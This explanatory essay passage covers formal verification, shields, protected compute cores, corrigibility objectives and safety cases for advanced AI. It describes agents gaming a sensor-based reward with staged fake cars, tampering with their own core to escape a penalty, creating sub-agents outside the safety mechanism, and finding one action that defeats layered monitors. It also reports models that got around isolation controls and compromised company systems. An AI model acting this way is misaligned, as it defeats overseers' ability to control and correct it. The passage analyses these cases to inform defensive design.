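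Such proofs usually work by *bound propagation*. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each quantity in the network that is certain to contain its true value. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

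Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2. A verifier that treats them as independent computes a range of −4 to 4 for y₁ + y₂. But y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, so the true range is −2 to 2. If the safety limit is 3, this verifier can't prove that the sum stays within the limit, even though it does. A verifier that tracks how each quantity depends on the original inputs finds the exact range.

Neither method ever certifies a false bound, but both may end without an answer. A *complete* verifier, which always reaches an answer, has to split the problem into cases. In a common type of network, each unit (a *ReLU*) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the bounds don't determine which case applies to 30 of these units, the verifier may have to check up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Verification for these networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known complete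 method grows exponentially.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, which has about a billion weights. Calculating its bounds took 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. The network is large by the field's standards, but its single hidden layer is far simpler than the many layers of a language model. The experiment measured memory use and did not prove a safety property.

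The same technique was much less useful for deeper networks. Splitting a network across two processors barely changed the bounds for a two-layer network but moved those for a six-layer network by more than 700. The six-layer bounds were still valid but probably too wide to prove anything of interest. A different way of dividing the work between processors left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. The researchers used it to complete a proof for an image classifier from the field's 2024 competition.

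That annual competition gives the best overview of progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Most of the 2026 tools ran on a machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor, and the time limits for each set of problems totalled at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural-network verification as an open problem.

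Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs on a computer that rounds them. Near the edge of a specification, rounding can decide whether the network violates it. The organisers therefore fixed the software that runs each network, and they gave points for counterexamples that missed the output limits by no more than 0.0001. But they did not let such near misses overturn another tool's proof. So a proof about a specific network has its own set of assumptions A, including how the hardware does arithmetic.

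A safety mechanism that does not depend on the learning algorithm still needs a specification. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that formal methods need a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that people who had one would probably not need a neural network. This applies most to tasks such as recognising a pedestrian. In control tasks with a few physical variables, such as avoiding collisions between aircraft, engineers can state useful limits and verify a network against them. Shields also suit these control tasks best.

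Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do, might eventually allow stronger proofs by turning a network into something people can specify and check. This worked in Tegmark's example of a network that adds numbers, a task with a one-line specification. Melo and colleagues would rather build new architectures with guarantees from the start than explain trained networks afterwards, but they offer no experiments showing that such architectures could match the networks now in use.

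## What an AGI-level system would have to satisfy

Suppose the hospital replaces its cart's network with an AGI-level system that also orders drugs, answers e-mail and writes software. The proof about the brake controller still holds, but its assumptions describe the wiring and the sensors, and a more capable learner has more ways to alter both. A mechanism proved safe today would still protect people only if six conditions hold:

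1. The system's actions, or its predictions, pass through the interface that the proof describes.
2. Learned predictions are accurate wherever safety depends on them.
3. The mechanism stays intact.
4. Exploration does not damage the mechanism.
5. Any agents that the system creates work under the same mechanism.
6. The mechanism costs little enough that people keep using it.

A speed limiter with an ordinary sensor uses no learned predictions, so it does not need condition 2. Holtman's safety layer needs all six.

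### Actions and predictions at the interface

The brake controller limits the cart's speed only if nothing else can move the cart or change the controller. An AGI-level system could e-mail a porter and ask him to push the cart down a ramp, or write an update for the controller's software. The theorem covers only requested speeds, so it does not rule out either action.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guarding AI with simpler components that engineers can fully understand. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it crosses the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can then take over. The paper also suggests changing the task to suit the guard. A driverless shuttle bus with its own track, for instance, does not need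 to recognise pedestrians. The equivalent for a general assistant might be to remove its access to e-mail, which would make it much less useful.

Engineers can gather evidence for this condition by listing every output of the system and tracing each one to a filter. The list has to include text that people read, because the brake controller does not limit what a nurse does when she acts on the system's advice.

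Holtman's layer requires a system that separates predictions from choices, and a programmer can confirm this separation by reading the code. If a single network turns camera images directly into actions, its developer could train it to report predictions as well, but would have no proof that its actions depend on those predictions.

### Tying predictions to real things

Holtman's requirement of reasonable learning is that a model's predictions be close enough to reality for every state and action. Besides being accurate, the model's variables must stand for the right things, which *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* treats as a problem of *symbol grounding*.

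In Holtman's car factory, a sensor counts finished petrol cars, and the payload reward function pays the average count that the agent's model gives:

R = Σ v · P(count = v)

If the model gives counts of 8 and 12 a probability of 1/2 each, the reward is 10. But the agent could earn the same reward, and still predict the count with perfect accuracy, by staging scenes in front of the sensor that look like finished cars. Holtman expects people to discover such loopholes and close them through the input terminal.

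A system can fail fatally when it cannot settle on what a signal stands for, as happened in Arizona in 2018. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that an Uber self-driving car detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The sensor systems labeled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the software never determined her path. A shield with a perfect rule for pedestrians would not have helped if it had relied on those labels.

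Bloomfield and Rushby favour perception systems that use the world model to predict the next sensor readings. The prediction errors give a continuous check on the model. This check would probably detect a model that confuses vehicles with bicycles, since the two move differently. It would not detect the staged cars, because the sensor readings would match the model's predictions.

### Protecting the computing core

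Holtman's theorems hold in every environment that fits the mathematical model, whatever its probabilities. But the model leaves out the agent's *compute core*, its processors, memory and software. In the proofs, the core is what Holtman calls a "Platonic" entity, a mathematical object that nothing in the world can damage, even though a real core can lose power or be hit by a robot.

Holtman therefore sketches a physical design for the factory. The core stands in its own building, some distance from the production lines, and the input terminal is farther away still. Long cables, most of them underground, connect the core to the terminal, the sensors and the machinery. Backup batteries can power the core until it has shut down safely. Inside the building, at least 5 metres of mostly empty space surround the core on every side, and sensors on the core's surface monitor this space. If anything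 new enters, they alert human responders and send a signal to the agent, whose payload function subtracts a penalty.

The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by tampering with the core. Suppose the factory normally makes 10 cars per step, each worth 1 point, and γ = 0.9. Holtman caps the rewarded count at twice the expected production, or 20. Even if the agent falsifies the count forever, its total reward is at most 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 points, compared with 100 for normal production. A penalty of 200 points is therefore enough. Holtman warns against making it arbitrarily large, because a capable agent would then stop making cars and put all its resources into protecting the core from natural disasters and possible attackers. This might endanger people who never meant to attack it.

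The penalty deters the agent only if the agent predicts it. In one of Holtman's thought experiments, the agent paints pink polka dots on a robot and sends it into the core's building. The learner has no data on spotted robots and wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance of the penalty at each step. If the robot needs ten steps inside, the agent expects to lose about 0.27% of 200 points, or roughly half a point, and to gain up to 100. It therefore corrupts its own software, after which the theorem no longer applies to it.

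Holtman considers this sequence of errors very unlikely and suggests estimating its probability with simulations, since the physics of a robot entering a building is fairly simple. He expects more trouble from a second kind of error, in which the agent speeds up production without predicting that the change will make the factory explode 20 minutes later. Protecting the core would not prevent this error, because the core stays intact. He thinks the remaining risk would be even harder to estimate for an agent that deals mainly with people.

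He also describes a decoy, a button in the factory with the same kind of monitored zone around it. The agent earns a high reward for pressing the button without setting off the sensors, but any press also shuts the agent down. An agent that learned to fool the sensors would earn more by pressing the button first, so it would shut itself down before attacking the core.

Nobody can prove that 5 metres is enough. Holtman compares the choice to the safety factor in bridge building, where engineers might divide the strength of the steel by 3. The factor covers some variation they can measure, such as differences between beams, and some they can't, such as how wind and traffic might combine to make the bridge sway. Professions choose such numbers through what Holtman calls a *safety culture*, a shared set of written and unwritten rules for decisions that evidence alone cannot settle. He expects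 AGI safety to depend partly on such cultures.

Isolation has already failed in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models under evaluation got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

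### Exploring without breaking the mechanism

A learning agent that tries random actions may damage its safety mechanism by accident. Suppose 1% of the available actions would damage it, and the agent acts at random on 1% of its steps. The chance of damage is then 1 in 10,000 per step, or about 63% over 10,000 steps.

Exploring less often over time reduces the risk. If the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, it takes about 14 random actions on average in its first million steps, and the expected total grows without limit. With probability 1/t², the expected total never exceeds 1.65, which is much safer. But the agent then learns very little from exploring, and it no longer meets the safe-interruption theorem's requirement to try every action infinitely often.

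A shield checks random actions as strictly as planned ones, so it still blocks unsafe actions during exploration as long as its model is correct. Holtman's breach penalty affects only planned actions, so his design turns exploration off whenever the sensors detect something in the monitored zone. This prevents further random moves near the core, but a random move can still send a robot there. He also suggests training the agent in a simulation first, although he describes safe exploration in the real world as a largely open problem.

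Ebtekar and Cohen leave exploration to mentors, who can keep away from the core and its cables. An operator would therefore need evidence that the mentors recognise the parts the mechanism depends on, including any the agent has rebuilt since the mentors last took control.

### Agents that create other agents

An AGI-level system that writes software could write another agent. If the new agent runs outside the mechanism, the proof about the original agent still holds but does not cover the new agent's actions.

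Holtman regards proofs about such sub-agents as largely an open problem, partly because a model with many interacting agents is so complicated. He notes that in some competitive situations an agent can win by building a sub-agent that nobody can stop. His penalties for losing flexibility might encourage an agent to build only sub-agents that it can easily stop or redirect, but he expects this and does not prove it. Even a proof might not be enough, because *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes an agent that provably meets every listed requirement, including the one about sub-agents, and is still less corrigible than its designers would like.

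Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

- **Deference:** the agent scores +1 for waiting for a person's approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
- **Switch access:** it loses points if its action changes the predicted chance that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** it scores +1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
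- **Low impact:** it loses points for changing how well various other goals could still be achieved.
- **Task reward:** it scores between −B and B for ordinary usefulness.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, U = α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with weights far enough apart that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose B = 1, the weights are 20, 15, 10, 8 and 1, and any irreversible action scores −0.5 or worse for impact. Acting without approval loses the agent 2 × 20 = 40 points. It could gain at most 30 in return (20 for truthfulness, 8 for low impact and 2 for the task), so the safety margin is 10 points. A lie also has a margin of 10 (20 points lost against at most 10 gained), and an irreversible action has a margin of 2 (4 lost against at most 2 gained).

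These margins convert learning errors into a probability of failure. If an agent's expected score is within ε of the best possible score, and a certain failure always costs at least Δ, the probability of that failure is at most ε/Δ. Adding up the three kinds of failure gives

Pr(failure) ≤ (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/2) · ε = 0.7ε

where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned objectives. If both errors are 0.01, then ε is 0.05 and the probability of failure is at most 3.5%. In the general form of a learner-independent guarantee, the class 𝓛 contains every learner whose errors stay within these limits.

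Those limits are hard to check. The paper's abstract describes the objectives as learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error on any possible history. If the learned truthfulness score is wrong about one message in a million, the average error is tiny but the largest error is 20 points. The bound is then far above 1 and useless. Testing on sample conversations can't rule out such an error.

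Nayebi extends the result to T steps, during which the agent may also create others. The bound becomes

Pr(any failure) ≤ ε_γ · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here ε_γ combines the two errors, and C is again the sum of the reciprocals of the margins. Each margin is first reduced by 2Sγ/(1 − γ), because the agent might accept a failure now in return for higher scores later. S is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. Every margin must still be positive after this reduction.

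This requirement is very restrictive. If m is the smallest margin, the ordering of the weights forces α₂, α₃ and α₄ each to exceed m, and α₁ to exceed 2m. S is therefore more than 5m, so m can exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ) only if γ is below 1/11. A reward one step away then counts for less than a tenth as much as the same reward now, so the theorem covers only extremely short-sighted agents. Over ten steps, the last factor in the bound exceeds 2.5 billion. Larger weights do not help, because S grows with the margins. The one-step theorem usefully relates learning errors to safety, but the extension is too weak for an agent that plans ahead.

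Nayebi handles new agents by defining the action "create an agent" so that the new agent receives the same five objectives, unchanged. Inheritance is therefore an assumption about this action, and it does not cover an agent that rents a server and writes a different program there. If an attacker overwrites the objectives, no general test can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, as with the impossibility results about harm. Nayebi instead proposes checking the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

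Control over hardware might provide better evidence. If every computer the system can use sends its outputs through the same shield, any new agent running on one of them is subject to that shield, whatever its code. The operator then has to show that the system can't obtain other computers, which depends mainly on isolation and access rights.

### A cost that people will accept

A safety mechanism must be practical enough that its users don't switch it off. Nayebi's ideal agent waits for approval before every action. If the hospital's system takes 1,000 actions a day and each approval needs 30 seconds, one person would spend more than eight hours a day approving them. As with CaMeL's requests for confirmation, people would probably start approving actions without reading them.

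Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear power stations avoid frequent emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Many stations have a *limitation system* that acts before the shutdown system, making smaller corrections while the plant keeps running. Engineers rely on the shutdown system for the safety guarantee, but the limitation system makes shutdowns rare enough to tolerate. Similarly, a cautious planner inside a cart's shield could slow the cart early so that the shield seldom has to brake hard.

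Developers accept some security measures that delay their work. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a significant number of jobs involving its most capable models would remain paused until they met stricter security requirements. But that decision followed a serious incident, so it does not show what a developer would accept without one, when competitors are close behind. Better evidence would come from measuring how much useful work gets done with and without the mechanism, and how often staff bypass it.

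### Combining several layers

Because any of these conditions may fail, Holtman recommends several independent safety layers. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause, such as a broken sensor that both use. This cause occurs 0.1% of the time and defeats both layers at once. Each layer also fails for separate reasons 0.9% of the time. The probability that both fail is about

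0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

or 0.11%, eleven times as high as before. A third layer with the same weakness would lower this only to about 0.10%, although three fully independent layers would fail together just once in a million times.

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply failure rates in this way, because nobody has a feasible way to show that failures are independent. Some situations are difficult for every system, whoever built it. They also criticise designs for self-driving cars in which the main system and its safety monitor use the same world model. If the model is missing a pedestrian, neither system will brake for her.

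A capable agent can create the shared cause itself. A broken sensor fails at random, but an agent that gains from getting past both layers can search for one action that defeats them together. If both use the same camera, a single convincing fake image may be enough. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If each attempt has a 0.11% chance of success, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a two-in-three chance of getting through, compared with about 10% if the layers fail independently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Internal use of one such model revealed failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed.

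Proofs help designers look for shared causes of failure, because every proof comes with a list of assumptions. If the shield and the verifier both assume that the speed sensor is accurate, a faulty sensor can defeat both, so the designer can give one of them a different sensor. The lists do not include assumptions that nobody noticed, such as the assumption that no single maintenance password opens both systems.

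### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to apply *safety cases* to the most advanced AI systems. A safety case is an organised argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. For the hospital cart, the main claim might be "the cart never exceeds 1.5 metres per second on the wards". A proof about the brake controller would support one part of that claim, and wiring diagrams, sensor tests and records of who can change the software would have to support the rest.

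By August 2026 developers were asking for some of this evidence before continuing their own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. A learner-independent proof can help validate the safeguards, which means checking that the mechanism works and stays intact. It provides no evidence of alignment, because alignment concerns the learner itself.

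Tests alone can't establish very low failure rates. For commercial aircraft, the target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion hours. Testing one system for that long would take about 115,000 years. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another n, if nothing else is known about it. But if engineers already have good reasons to be 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more.

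That prior confidence has to come from understanding how the system works. Engineers can have it for a brake controller or a small proof checker, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt they can for a large neural network. The network may also change every few months, so its past record would be evidence about a different system. The brake controller's fault-free hours still count as evidence after each change, as long as the new network uses the same interface and doesn't modify the controller.
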